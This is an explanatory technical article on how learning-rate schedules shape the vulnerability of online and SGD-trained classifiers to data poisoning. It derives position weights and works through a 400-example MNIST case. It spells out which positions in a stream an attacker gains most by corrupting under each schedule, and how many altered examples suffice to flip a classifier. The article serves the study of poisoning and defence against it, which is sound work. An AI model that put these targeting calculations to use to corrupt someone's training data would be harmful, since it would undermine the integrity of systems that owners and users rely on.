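# Learning-rate schedules and vulnerability to data poisoning

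## Learning from a stream and the adversary who alters it

A learning-rate schedule sets how strongly a machine-learning model responds to each successive piece of training data. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts some of that data to make the trained model misbehave. When a model learns from examples one at a time, some usually influence it more than others. The schedule helps determine which ones do, and an adversary who can corrupt only a few examples will want to corrupt those.

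Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) gave the problem its standard form in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. They also reported that learners whose learning rates fall quickly seemed especially vulnerable, a finding that is hard to understand without first describing both the learner and the adversary.

### One step of learning

A learner might estimate a single number, such as the delivery time of a takeaway in minutes. Its current estimate w is 30, and the next delivery takes 38. A loss function measures how wrong the estimate was. If the loss is ½(w − 38)², its gradient, meaning its slope at the current estimate, is w − 38 = −8. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η (also called the step size) and subtracts the result from w. With η = 0.1, the new estimate is 30 − 0.1 × (−8) = 30.8. The learner then discards the record and waits for the next one.

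If someone falsifies the record to read 58 minutes, the same step takes the estimate to 32.8. Adding 20 minutes to the record has raised the estimate by 2 minutes more than the true record would have, which is the learning rate of 0.1 times the size of the change. At a rate of 0.01, the difference would have been 0.2 minutes.

Most models hold many numbers, in a weight vector w. Wang and Chaudhuri study linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input x by its weight, add up the results and predict a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of the sum. The training examples (x_t, y_t) arrive as a stream, an ordered sequence of T examples, each used once. Online gradient descent begins from a starting model w_0 and at each example makes the update

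w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t (∇ℓ(w_t, (x_t, y_t)) + ∇Ω(w_t)).

Here ∇ is the gradient and ℓ is the loss on the current example. For logistic regression, the model in their experiments, ℓ = log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is small when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Ω is the regulariser, a penalty that discourages large weights. The usual choice is Ω(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖², whose gradient λw pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, regardless of the example. Stochastic gradient descent takes the same step on examples drawn from a stored dataset, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, gives essentially this formula.

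### Three schedules

The subscript on η_t is where the schedule comes in. Wang and Chaudhuri compare three.

| Schedule | Learning rate at step t | Rate at step 100, if the first step has rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | η_t = η | 0.1 |
| Slow decay | η_t proportional to 1/√t | 0.01 |
| Fast decay | η_t = c/t | 0.001 |

(With w_0 as the starting model, the examples carry the numbers 0 to T − 1. In the two decaying formulas t has to count from 1, or the first step would divide by zero.)

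Practitioners lower the learning rate during training because large steps make quick progress early on, when the model is far from a good answer, but do harm later. Each example gives only a noisy indication of how to improve the model, and large steps make the model respond too strongly to that noise. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to hold the rate fixed until progress stalls, then cut it and repeat. Small steps also slow any remaining progress, as *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) points out for image generators.

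Fast decay has theoretical support. For losses with curvature of at least α everywhere, the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a strong guarantee for the rate 1/(αt). The regulariser above adds curvature λ to any convex loss, including logistic loss. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore set their fast rate to η_0/(λt), where η_0 is tuned, so that c = η_0/λ. The default rate for linear classifiers in scikit-learn is also a form of fast decay, 1/(α(t_0 + t)), where α is now the strength of the regulariser and the offset t_0 keeps the first steps to a sensible size.

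### What the adversary can do

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Spam filters are the classic target. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Outside the laboratory, according to the security blog Securelist, spam groups have tried to shift Google's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam".

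The adversary in Wang and Chaudhuri's paper modifies existing examples but does not insert new ones, so the stream keeps its length. Before choosing what to change, the adversary knows the entire stream in order, the training algorithm, its settings and any defences. It may modify up to K examples at any positions, where K is its budget.

The learner projects each arriving example, including any the adversary has rewritten, onto a bounded feasible set, which means moving anything outside the set to the nearest point inside. Without this restriction, a single record could ruin the estimate. At a rate of 0.1, a reported delivery time of 10,000 minutes would raise it from 30 to 1,027. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, every feature must lie between −1 and 1 and the label must be +1 or −1.

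Under this restriction, an example can move the weights of a logistic regression model by at most η_t√d at the step where it arrives, where η_t is the learning rate and d is the number of features. This is because the gradient of the logistic loss is never longer than x, and x is never longer than √d when every feature is between −1 and 1. With 50 features and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is about 0.71.

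An adversary can move a model far by adding many examples, even if each one can move it only slightly. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied a learner that has a constant learning rate η and discards every input whose norm exceeds a limit R. They proved that an adversary who appends examples can still bring the model within any small distance ε of a chosen target, and that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For small R, the number also scales as 1/(ηR). With a tighter limit or a lower learning rate, the adversary needs more examples but can still get as close to the target.

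### Which assumptions are strong

It is reasonable to assume the adversary has some of this knowledge. Schedules are often library defaults, and Wang and Chaudhuri argue that adversaries can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters and that security should not rest on keeping them secret. It is also reasonable to assume the adversary has a small budget.

To choose the best alteration to example 50, the adversary has to know how examples 51 to T will change the model afterwards. Wang and Chaudhuri assume it does, and concede that the assumption is strong. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, call such attacks "clairvoyant". The adversary in their paper knows the update rule, the starting model and the data so far, but neither the examples to come nor the distribution that produces them. It estimates that distribution from the examples it has seen, plans several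 steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. In their experiments the resulting attacks came close to optimal, so not knowing the future may weaken an attack less than one would expect. But they penalize each alteration, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri limit the number of alterations, so we can't infer from their result how well an adversary without foresight would do with at most K alterations.

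NIST gives the usual reason for studying such a well-informed adversary anyway, which is to test a system against the worst case. The results are best read as upper limits on what a real adversary could do with the same budget.

For learning-rate schedules, though, the most important assumption is that the adversary can choose which positions in the stream to alter. Suppose the adversary may alter 40 examples in a stream of 400, and the final model depends mostly on the last 40. An adversary who can choose positions will alter exactly those. If the learner shuffles the data after the adversary has finished, only about 4 of the 40 altered examples will land there on average. With shuffling, the adversary's expected total influence is 40 times the average influence of a position. Without it, the total is the sum of the 40 largest influences. When all positions have equal influence, the adversary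 does about equally well in both cases.

Shuffling a stored dataset takes little computation, and scikit-learn does it by default. A model that has to learn from each record as it arrives cannot shuffle without waiting to collect a batch. Even for stored data, the protection depends on who controls the shuffling. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can change only the order of the data. Feeding a neural network the same batches of images in an order chosen by the adversary cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition test, from about 76% to between 51% and 54%. The same attack had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles.

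### What the adversary wants

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two goals. Let f(w) measure how bad a model w is for its owner, for example by the share of new inputs it gets wrong.

In a semi-online attack, the adversary maximises only f(w_T), the badness of the final model. This objective fits a company that trains a spam filter in one pass over its archive and then installs the result. Nobody uses the intermediate models, so their quality does not matter.

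In a fully-online attack, the adversary maximises the sum f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T), because every model in the sequence is used. Wang and Chaudhuri's example is a tool that predicts stock prices and keeps learning as it trades. *Ad Click Prediction* describes Google's system for predicting clicks on advertisements, which also relies on an online learning algorithm. A competitor who wanted to spoil that system would care about every hour of bad predictions.

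The adversary's goal affects how useful it is to alter an example at a given position in the stream, independently of the learning-rate schedule. Under the fully-online goal, altering the first example can affect every term of the sum, while altering the last can affect only one. The adversary therefore has a reason to act early that it lacks under the semi-online goal.

The 2018 paper uses "fully-online" to describe only the adversary's goal. In the 2019 paper by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, the term also describes a weaker adversary, who sees only the past and can add examples only at positions fixed in advance. The 2018 meaning is more useful for questions about schedules.

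### Why order matters

Much of the earlier work on poisoning concerned offline learners, which have access to the whole dataset and look for the model with the lowest total loss on it. The order of the data does not affect this total, because it is a sum. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the regulariser makes its lowest point unique, a learner that finds that point exactly will return the same model whatever the order of the data.

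A learner that takes one step per example and then stops never exactly minimises the total loss, and its final estimate depends on the order of the examples. In the earlier delivery example, the estimate starts at 30 minutes. Suppose the learning rate is a constant 0.5 and two deliveries arrive, one taking 50 minutes and the other 40. If the 50 comes first, the estimate moves to 40 and stays there. If the 40 comes first, the estimate moves to 35 and then to 42.5. An offline learner that minimises the total loss over both records gets 45 in either order.

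An adversary who may add 20 minutes to one of the two records can raise the final estimate more by altering the second. This raises the estimate by 10 minutes, while altering the first raises it by only 5, because the second step then moves the estimate halfway toward an honest record.

Shumailov and colleagues write out the general version for a constant rate. Over one pass through the data, the model changes, to a first approximation, by −η times the sum of all the gradients at the starting model, which does not depend on order. The next term does depend on order. It is η² times a sum over pairs of steps, in which the gradient of the earlier step is multiplied by the curvature of the loss at the later one. In the delivery example, the first approximation takes the estimate from 30 to 45 in either order. The correction is −5 if the 50 comes first and −2.5 if it comes second, which accounts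 for the whole difference. A stream of N steps contains about N²/2 such pairs, so order can matter even at a small learning rate if the stream is long enough.

Learning from a stream gives the adversary an opportunity but also makes the attack harder to plan. Altering one example changes every later model, and Wang and Chaudhuri note that the mathematical shortcuts behind many offline attacks no longer work. The adversary must also choose which positions to alter, and there are more than 10^55 ways to pick 40 examples out of 400. If the adversary could tell from the learning-rate schedule alone which positions count most, it could skip nearly all of that search, and a defender could use the same knowledge to decide which examples to guard.

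The learning-rate schedule affects which examples can do the most harm, and how much. The delivery example shows two opposing effects. The learning rate when an example arrives determines how far it moves the model, and the learning rates at all later steps determine how much of that movement remains. Under a constant rate, every example gets the same learning rate, so the last one has the most influence because no later steps erase its effect. Under a falling rate, early examples move the model further and later steps erase less of that movement. Whether early or late examples have more influence then depends on how fast the rate falls and on the curvature of the loss.

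## How much each training example counts in the final model

Each position in the training stream has a number that combines the size of the step taken there with how much of that step all the later steps erase. If the loss is simple enough, this number is exactly the share of the final model that comes from the example at that position. It depends on the learning-rate schedule and the curvature of the loss, but not on what the examples contain, so both an adversary and a defender can calculate it before any data arrives.

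The examples are numbered 1 to T, and w_t is the model after training on example t. The final model, w_T, is also called the last iterate.

### Following one change to the end of the stream

Suppose an adversary alters example t, and the model ends up a small vector δ away from where the honest example would have taken it. Example t + 1 is honest, but the learner now computes its gradient at a slightly different point. The gradient differs by about H_{t+1}δ, where H_{t+1} is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. After the step, the gap between the two models is therefore

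δ − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}δ = (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Every later step multiplies the gap by another factor of the same kind. This is the chain rule applied once per step.

The simplest alteration is to remove the example altogether. The gap then starts out as η_t g_t, where g_t is the gradient of the missing example, and by the end of the stream it is approximately

(I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) η_t g_t.

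η_t is the step size at t, and the product in front of it is the erasure. If the adversary replaces the example instead of removing it, the difference between the old and new gradients takes the place of g_t.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, brought this formula into data attribution, the study of which training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. They wanted to find and delete harmful examples, and they named the true gap "SGD-influence". To check the formula, they trained logistic regression on 200 examples, then retrained with each example left out in turn. The formula ranked the examples in nearly the right order of influence, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) that averaged between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. The correlation was lower for small neural networks.

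An older method, the influence function, scored 0.70 to 0.85 on the same logistic regressions. It uses only the gradient and curvature at the end of training, so two identical examples always get the same score wherever they appear in the training sequence, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. The influence function therefore can't be used to find out which positions matter.

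The formula is an approximation because the Hessian can change between one model and the other. Hara and colleagues also prove limits on the true gap. If the curvature of the loss lies between λ and Λ in every direction, and no learning rate exceeds 1/Λ, the length of the true gap lies between

η_t (1 − η_{t+1}Λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T Λ) ‖g_t‖ and η_t (1 − η_{t+1}λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T λ) ‖g_t‖.

Computing the influence of every position takes only one backward pass through the stream. The calculation starts at the end, with the direction in which a change to the final model would matter, and multiplies that vector by one factor per step on the way back. Wang and Chaudhuri use the same recursion for attack. Their adversary needs the effect of each example on the final loss, and gets all T of them in time proportional to Td² for d features. For logistic regression each factor is

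(1 − η_s λ)I − η_s p_s(1 − p_s) x_s x_sᵀ,

where p_s is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example s. (Their appendix prints 2λ here, although the regulariser they describe gives λ.) The regulariser shrinks the gap equally in all directions, while the example shrinks it only along its own feature vector x_s. And since p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½ and close to zero when the model is confident, examples that the model already gets confidently right erase very little.

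### Position weights

The approximation becomes exact when the loss is a parabola with the same curvature μ for every example. In one dimension this is the loss (μ/2)(w − x_t)², whose gradient is μ(w − x_t). The delivery-time estimate used this loss with μ = 1. One step gives

w_t = (1 − η_t μ) w_{t−1} + η_t μ x_t,

which is a weighted average of the old model and the new example. Applying the step T times gives a weighted average of everything the learner has seen:

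w_T = a_0 w_0 + a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + … + a_T x_T.

The position weight of example t is

a_t = η_t μ (1 − η_{t+1}μ)(1 − η_{t+2}μ) ⋯ (1 − η_T μ),

and the starting model keeps the share a_0 = (1 − η_1 μ)(1 − η_2 μ) ⋯ (1 − η_T μ). These shares sum to 1. To see why, suppose that w_0 and every example equal 7. Each step then averages 7 with 7, so the final model is 7, and that is possible only if the weights add up to 1. As long as no η_t μ is larger than 1, no weight is negative.

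In the earlier example with two deliveries and a constant learning rate of 0.5, the starting estimate has a weight of 0.25 in the final estimate, the first delivery 0.25 and the second 0.5. The second delivery has twice the weight of the first, so falsifying its record changed the final estimate twice as much.

A schedule that gives one position more weight has to take it from the others or from the starting model. Comparing neighbours shows where the weight goes. The ratio of a_{t+1} to a_t is η_{t+1} / (η_t(1 − η_{t+1}μ)), and a little rearranging shows that the later example counts more exactly when

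1/η_{t+1} − 1/η_t < μ.

Whether earlier or later examples weigh more depends on how fast the reciprocal of the learning rate grows. If it grows by less than μ per step, later examples weigh more. If it grows by more than μ per step, earlier examples weigh more, because the learning rate falls faster than later updates erase the earlier examples' influence.

### How far K altered examples can move the model

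When an adversary changes x_t to some other value x_t′, the final model changes by a_t(x_t′ − x_t). The final model is a weighted sum, so the effects of several alterations simply add up. Let D be the diameter of the feasible set, meaning the greatest distance between any two points that the learner will accept. No single alteration can then move the model by more than a_t D, and an adversary with a budget of K can move it by at most

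D × (the sum of the K largest position weights).

If the learner accepts delivery times between 10 and 60 minutes, D is 50. In the stream of two deliveries, an adversary who alters one record can move the estimate by at most 50 × 0.5 = 25 minutes. The shift is that large only if the honest record is at one end of the range and the adversary changes it to the other. If the honest record is near the middle, the adversary can move the estimate by only about half as much.

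The K largest weights among the T examples sum to at least K/T of the total weight, and to exactly K/T only when all the examples weigh the same. If the starting model has no weight left, an adversary who alters 1% of the examples can therefore move an equally weighted model by at most 1% of D. Any unequal weighting raises that limit.

A looser version of the bound covers logistic regression. Each gradient has length at most √d, so replacing one example with another changes the gradient by at most 2√d. If the rates are small enough for the limits of Hara and colleagues to apply, each later step multiplies the resulting gap by at most 1 − η_s λ, where λ is the strength of the regulariser. Adding up K such gaps, we find that the adversary can move the weight vector by at most 2√d/λ times the sum of the K largest position weights, computed with μ = λ. This overstates the danger because it ignores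 all curvature except the regulariser's.

### Constant rates and slow decay

Under a constant rate the reciprocal 1/η does not grow at all, so each example weighs more than the one before it. The weights are

a_t = ημ(1 − ημ)^(T − t),

which fall geometrically into the past. An example about 1/(ημ) steps from the end has roughly 37% of the weight of the last one, and this distance is a convenient measure of the learner's memory. If ημ = 0.01, the memory is about 100 steps. An example 1,000 steps back has less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight of the last.

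The last K examples together have a weight of 1 − (1 − ημ)^K, which does not depend on the length of the stream. With ημ = 0.01, the last 69 examples have half the weight in the final model, whether the stream has a thousand examples or a million. Collecting more data while keeping the rate constant therefore gives no protection against an adversary who controls the end of the stream.

Lowering the constant learning rate lets older examples keep more influence on the final model, but it also preserves more of the starting model, w_0. After T examples, w_0 still accounts for about e^(−ημT) of the final model. With ημ = 0.001 and only 1,000 examples, that share is 37%.

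Slow decay sets η_t = η_0/√t. Near the end of the stream the rate is about η_0/√T, so the memory there is about √T/(η_0 μ) steps. Summing the later rates gives the approximate weight of every position:

a_t ≈ (η_0 μ/√t) × e^(−2η_0 μ(√T − √t)).

If η_0 μ = 0.1, the memory is about 1,000 steps in a stream of 10,000 examples (10% of the stream) and about 10,000 steps in a stream of a million (1%). An adversary who wants a given influence over the final model must therefore alter more examples in a longer stream, but a smaller fraction of the total.

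Even with slow decay, the first examples get the most weight if the stream ends early enough. The reciprocal of the learning rate, √t/η_0, grows by about 1/(2η_0√t) per step, which exceeds μ until t reaches roughly 1/(4η_0²μ²). The weights fall up to that point and rise after it. With η_0 μ = 0.1, the turning point comes at example 25, which hardly matters in a long stream. With η_0 μ = 0.01, it comes at example 2,500, so the weights in a shorter stream fall throughout.

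### Fast decay and the threshold at cμ = 1

Under fast decay, η_t = c/t, the reciprocal of the learning rate is t/c, which grows by exactly 1/c at every step. Whether later examples weigh more than earlier ones therefore depends only on whether 1/c is smaller or larger than μ, and the answer is the same throughout the stream.

To get the size of the weights, note that the later factors multiply to approximately e^(−cμ(1/(t+1) + … + 1/T)). The sum in the exponent is close to the natural logarithm of T/t, so the product is about (t/T)^(cμ). Multiplying by the step, cμ/t, gives

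a_t ≈ cμ · t^(cμ − 1) · T^(−cμ).

The exponent of t changes sign at cμ = 1. **Under fast decay, early examples dominate the final model only if cμ is less than 1. At cμ = 1 all examples count equally, and above 1 the late ones dominate.**

Under the same approximation, the model after the first tenth of a long stream has weight 0.1^(cμ) in the final model, and the last tenth contributes a weight of 1 − 0.9^(cμ).

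| cμ | Starting model and first tenth of the stream | Last tenth of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

For small cμ, the middle column overstates what is open to attack, because it includes the weight on the starting model w_0, which an adversary can't alter. At cμ = 0.2 in a stream of 10,000 examples, w_0 accounts for about 14 of the 63 percentage points. The first 1,000 examples account for the other 49, nearly five times their share under equal weights. As cμ approaches zero, the starting model keeps almost all the weight, and an adversary can do little, but only because the model learns little from any of the examples.

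The equal case predates the literature on online poisoning. *Pegasos*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues, describes a fast method for training support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that penalise an example only when it falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Each penalised example produces a correction v_i, its feature vector times its label, and other examples produce none. The penalty consists of two straight lines, so apart from the kink where they meet, all the curvature comes from the regulariser, which gives μ = λ. The learning rate is 1/(λt), so c = 1/λ and cμ = 1.

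Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the weight of each correction in their convergence proof. The correction from step i enters the model with weight 1/(λi). Step i + 1 multiplies it by i/(i + 1), the next step by (i + 1)/(i + 2), and so on. Most factors cancel, so after t steps the weight is 1/(λt) for every i. They also use this result to store the model in another form, as a count of how often each training example has produced a correction, with no record of when the corrections happened.

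Pegasos gives every correction equal weight in the final model, but the training examples are not quite interchangeable, because not every example produces a correction. The first example always does, because the model starts at all zeros and so gives that example a margin of zero. A later example produces one only if the current model misclassifies it or classifies it correctly by too small a margin. Altering an early example can therefore change which later ones produce corrections.

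Wang and Chaudhuri's fast schedule is η_0/(λt), with η_0 equal to 0.1, or 0.2 for the spam data. This is the Pegasos rule scaled down to a tenth or a fifth. In directions where the regulariser supplies all the curvature, cμ is therefore 0.1 or 0.2, far below the threshold. They conjectured that fast decay is vulnerable because the rate falls so rapidly that the classifier depends critically on a few initial points. The position weights support the conjecture for the schedule they used, but the small constant contributes as much to this dependence as the division by t does. With η_0 = 1, the same rule would have weighted early and late corrections equally in those directions.

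*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) independently derives the same weights for Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of an action by repeatedly averaging its old estimate with a new outcome. This update has the same form as the weighted average above, with the learning rate in place of η_t μ. The paper plots the weights for 1,000 updates under three learning rates. Under 1/t, all the weights equal 0.001. Under 11/(10 + t), which behaves like fast decay with cμ = 11, the last tenth of the updates gets about 68% of the weight. Under 1/√t, the weight is concentrated in the most recent updates, and the last one alone has a weight of 0.032.

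Jin and colleagues chose the middle option for reasons unrelated to security. Early outcomes in Q-learning rest on poor estimates, so equal weights would hurt accuracy, while a 1/√t learning rate would make the estimate depend too heavily on a few recent, noisy outcomes. A designer can shift the weighting from equal toward recent outcomes by choosing a constant.

Adding an offset to the schedule, as scikit-learn does with 1/(α(t_0 + t)), does not change the threshold, because the reciprocal of the learning rate still grows by α per step. In directions with curvature α, every example has weight 1/(t_0 + T) and the starting model has weight t_0/(t_0 + T), so the starting model counts as much as t_0 extra examples that an adversary cannot alter. Without an offset, the first steps of the c/t schedule overshoot the target when cμ is greater than 1.

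The slow fading at small cμ is easiest to see without noise. In *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) minimise x²/10, which has curvature 0.2, starting from x = 1. The minimum is at 0. With the rate 1/t, cμ = 0.2 and the influence of the starting point shrinks like t^(−1/5), so about 1.4% of it remains after a billion steps. (The paper gives more than 1.5%, slightly above the value of its own product.) With the rate 5/t, cμ = 1 and the first step lands exactly on 0. If an attacker placed a false record near the beginning of the stream, its effect would fade just as slowly under the 1/t rate as that of the starting point.

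### Rates that add up to a finite total

Under all three schedules, the starting model's share goes to zero as the stream gets longer, though under fast decay it may shrink extremely slowly. The share goes to zero because the learning rates add up to infinity, whether they are constant or fall as 1/√t or 1/t.

If a schedule decays fast enough, its learning rates have a finite sum. When every factor is between 0 and 1, the product (1 − η_1 μ)(1 − η_2 μ)⋯ has a positive limit if the rates have a finite sum and tends to zero otherwise. Under a schedule with a finite sum, w_0 and each early example therefore keep some influence on the model, no matter how much honest data follows.

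If η_t μ = 0.5/t² and the stream of examples is endless, the starting model keeps 36% of the final weight. The first example also has 36%, the second has 10%, the third has 5%, and all the others share the remaining 13%. An adversary who alters only the first example can move the final model by 36% of D, and more data will never remove this shift.

Exponential decay, in which each rate is a fixed fraction of the one before, also has a finite total, but here the outcome depends much more on the size of that total. Suppose the rate begins at 0.1 and drops by 1% per step, so that the rates add up to 10. With curvature 1, the starting model keeps a weight of about e^(−10), or a few thousandths of a percent, which is permanent but negligible. The reciprocal of the rate increases by a larger amount each step. That increase passes μ at around step 230, so the examples near that step have the most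 influence. All the examples after step 1,000 together have about 0.04% of the weight, however many there are. Poisoning examples at either end of a long stream is therefore less effective than poisoning those near step 230.

With the same schedule and a curvature of 0.1, the starting model has 37% of the weight in the final model, and the first example has more weight than any other example.

### Steep and flat directions

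A model with many weights has many curvatures. If the Hessian is the same at every step, the model splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each behaves like the one-dimensional learner with its own μ. Because the directions share one learning rate but have different values of μ, their position weights differ, and early examples can dominate in some directions while late examples dominate in others.

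Under fast decay, late examples count more than early ones only in directions where the curvature exceeds 1/c. Wang and Chaudhuri's main fast schedule has λ = 0.4 and η_0 = 0.1, so c is 0.25 and the threshold is 4. When features lie between −1 and 1, the curvature of logistic loss along any single feature is at most 0.25, or 0.65 with the regulariser added. Only a direction that combines many strongly correlated features could exceed 4.

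Rare features can produce flat directions. Suppose a spam filter is trained on emails that all contain one word, while another word appears in one email out of ten. If both words have similar values when they occur, the rare word's weight is corrected only a tenth as often, and the average curvature along it is about a tenth as large. A fast schedule with cμ = 2 for the common word has cμ = 0.2 for the rare one. An adversary targeting the common word would therefore falsify recent emails, while one targeting the rare word would falsify some of the first emails that contain it.

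Wang and colleagues (2024) express the same idea in terms of individual examples by replacing the Hessian with an approximation built from each example's gradient. The influence of an early example then equals its original step minus a sum over later examples, each weighted in proportion to how similar its gradient is to the early example's. They illustrate this with a text about quantum computing, whose influence fades if many similar texts follow it, because the model learns much the same thing from them, but lasts if hardly any do. The influence of an altered example on a subject that the rest of the stream rarely covers can therefore last a long time under any schedule whose rates have become small.

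With real losses, the Hessian changes from example to example, so the directions no longer separate cleanly. For a loss with curvature between λ and Λ, the bounds proved by Hara and colleagues become, under fast decay, roughly (c/t)(t/T)^(cΛ)‖g_t‖ and (c/t)(t/T)^(cλ)‖g_t‖. For gradients of a given length, both bounds are larger for early examples if cΛ is below 1 and for late examples if cλ is above 1. When 1 lies between cλ and cΛ, as it easily can, the schedule alone does not determine whether early or late examples count more, and the adversary has to know in which direction it wants to push the model.

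Curvature can also change as the model improves. The function x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, and Nemirovski and colleagues show that, with rates of c/t and no noise, the distance to the minimum shrinks no faster than 1/√(ln t), which is slower than any power of t. Logistic loss also flattens as the model's predictions become more confident. In a stream of easy examples, cμ can therefore start above 1 and end below it. Corrections from the middle of the stream, made just before the loss went flat, then last longer than the formula for a fixed μ would suggest. The regulariser limits this effect by keeping the curvature from falling below λ.

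## The three schedules compared on a stream of 400 examples

The position weights depend on the length of the stream, the learning rates and the curvature. Wang and Chaudhuri give the first two for an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a classifier learns to tell 1s from 7s. A random projection reduces each image to 50 features, and the stream has 400 examples. The constant rate is 0.005, slow decay is 0.1/√t, and fast decay is 0.1/(0.4t), or 0.25/t.

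These rates were chosen so that each learner would classify more than 90% of test images correctly after a clean stream. The total amount of learning still differs, since the 400 rates add up to 2.0 under the constant schedule, 3.9 under slow decay and 1.6 under fast decay. The starting model w_0 is already a working classifier, trained on a separate set of 400 examples that the adversary cannot alter. Any influence that w_0 keeps on the trained model therefore helps the defender.

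The calculation has to assume a value for the curvature μ and, as before, treats the loss as a parabola with the same μ for every example. The percentages below come from putting Wang and Chaudhuri's learning rates into the formula and are not results they measured.

### From step sizes to shares of the model

The first 10 steps account for 45% of the summed learning rate under fast decay, 13% under slow decay, and 2.5% under the constant rate. On these figures alone, both decaying schedules look front-loaded.

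Later steps erase much of that early movement. With μ = 1, the first 10 examples account for 22% of the final model under fast decay, 1.4% under slow decay and 0.7% under the constant rate. Slow decay starts with large steps, but its later steps are still large enough to erase almost all of the effect of the first few.

| Schedule (μ = 1) | Starting model | First 40 examples | Middle 320 | Last 40 |
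|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 3% | 65% | 18% |
| Slow decay | 2% | 4% | 75% | 19% |
| Fast decay | 18% | 38% | 41% | 3% |

The constant and slow-decay schedules give the last 40 examples almost the same weight because slow decay ends at 0.1/√400 = 0.005, which is also the constant rate. Fast decay ends at 0.000625, an eighth of that, so its last examples barely change the model.

### What 40 altered examples can do

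Wang and Chaudhuri used a budget of 40 examples, or 10% of the 400-example stream, when they recorded which MNIST positions one of their attacks chose. At μ = 1, the adversary's best choice is the last 40 examples under the constant rate or slow decay and the first 40 under fast decay. Those examples account for 18% of the final model under the constant rate, 19% under slow decay and 38% under fast decay, so fast decay roughly doubles the adversary's share for the same budget.

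To see what this means for predictions, suppose the model is a single number and only its sign matters, as in a classifier. Examples can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the range Wang and Chaudhuri allow for each feature. The starting model and the honest examples all have some positive value m. If the adversary sets examples with a total weight of s to −1, the final model is

(1 − s)m − s,

which is negative whenever m is less than s/(1 − s). Under fast decay, the adversary can flip the sign for any m below 0.62. Under the constant rate it can do so only below 0.22, and under slow decay only below 0.23. Honest data that point clearly but not overwhelmingly in one direction, with m = 0.4 for instance, would therefore withstand the attack under two of the schedules and fail under fast decay.

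The gap is proportionally wider when an attacker can alter fewer examples. One altered example can account for 6.1% of the final model under fast decay, compared with 0.5% under either of the other schedules. Ten can account for 22%, compared with 4.9%.

The figures above assume that the adversary can alter the examples in the best positions. If the learner shuffles the data after the attack, 40 altered examples account on average for 8.7% of the model under the constant rate, 9.8% under slow decay and 8.2% under fast decay. Fast decay is then slightly safer than the other two, because its starting model keeps more weight.

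Fast decay does best against an adversary who arrives late. Suppose the learner has finished its 400 examples and the adversary can only append new ones, as in the attack that Wang and colleagues analysed for a constant rate. If every new example sits at the adversary's target, each step at the constant rate of 0.005 closes 0.5% of the remaining distance, so the adversary needs 139 examples to move the learner halfway to the target. The adversary needs about 150 under slow decay and about 6,000 under fast decay.

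A longer stream also changes the comparison. With 4,000 examples and the same rates, the first 40 still account for 21% of the final model under fast decay, although they are now only 1% of the data. The last 40 still account for 18% under the constant rate, but their share drops to 6% under slow decay. So these last two schedules, which look interchangeable at 400 examples, differ by a factor of three at 4,000.

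### Changing the curvature

The experiment does not fix μ at 1. The regulariser supplies a curvature of 0.4, and the data add to it. For logistic regression, Bach and Moulines's *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning* gives an upper limit of R²/4 on the data's contribution, where R bounds the length of the inputs. With 50 features between −1 and 1, R² is at most 50, so the total could in principle reach 12.9. The total for real images should be well below that, because reaching it would require every feature to be −1 or 1 and the model to assign every example a probability of 0.5.

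The next table gives, for each of four curvatures, the largest share of the final model that 40 examples can have and the positions of those examples in the stream.

| Curvature μ | Constant | Slow decay | Fast decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8%, end | 12%, start | 28%, start |
| 1 | 18%, end | 19%, end | 38%, start |
| 2 | 33%, end | 34%, end | 29%, start |
| 4 | 55%, end | 56%, end | 10%, anywhere |

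Under the constant rate and slow decay, the share rises steadily with curvature, because steeper losses give each new example more weight and reduce the weight of older ones faster. Under fast decay, the share rises and then falls. It is lower at μ = 0.4 because the starting model still has 51% of the weight, which leaves less for any example. It falls at high curvature because even the small late steps remove much of the early examples' effect.

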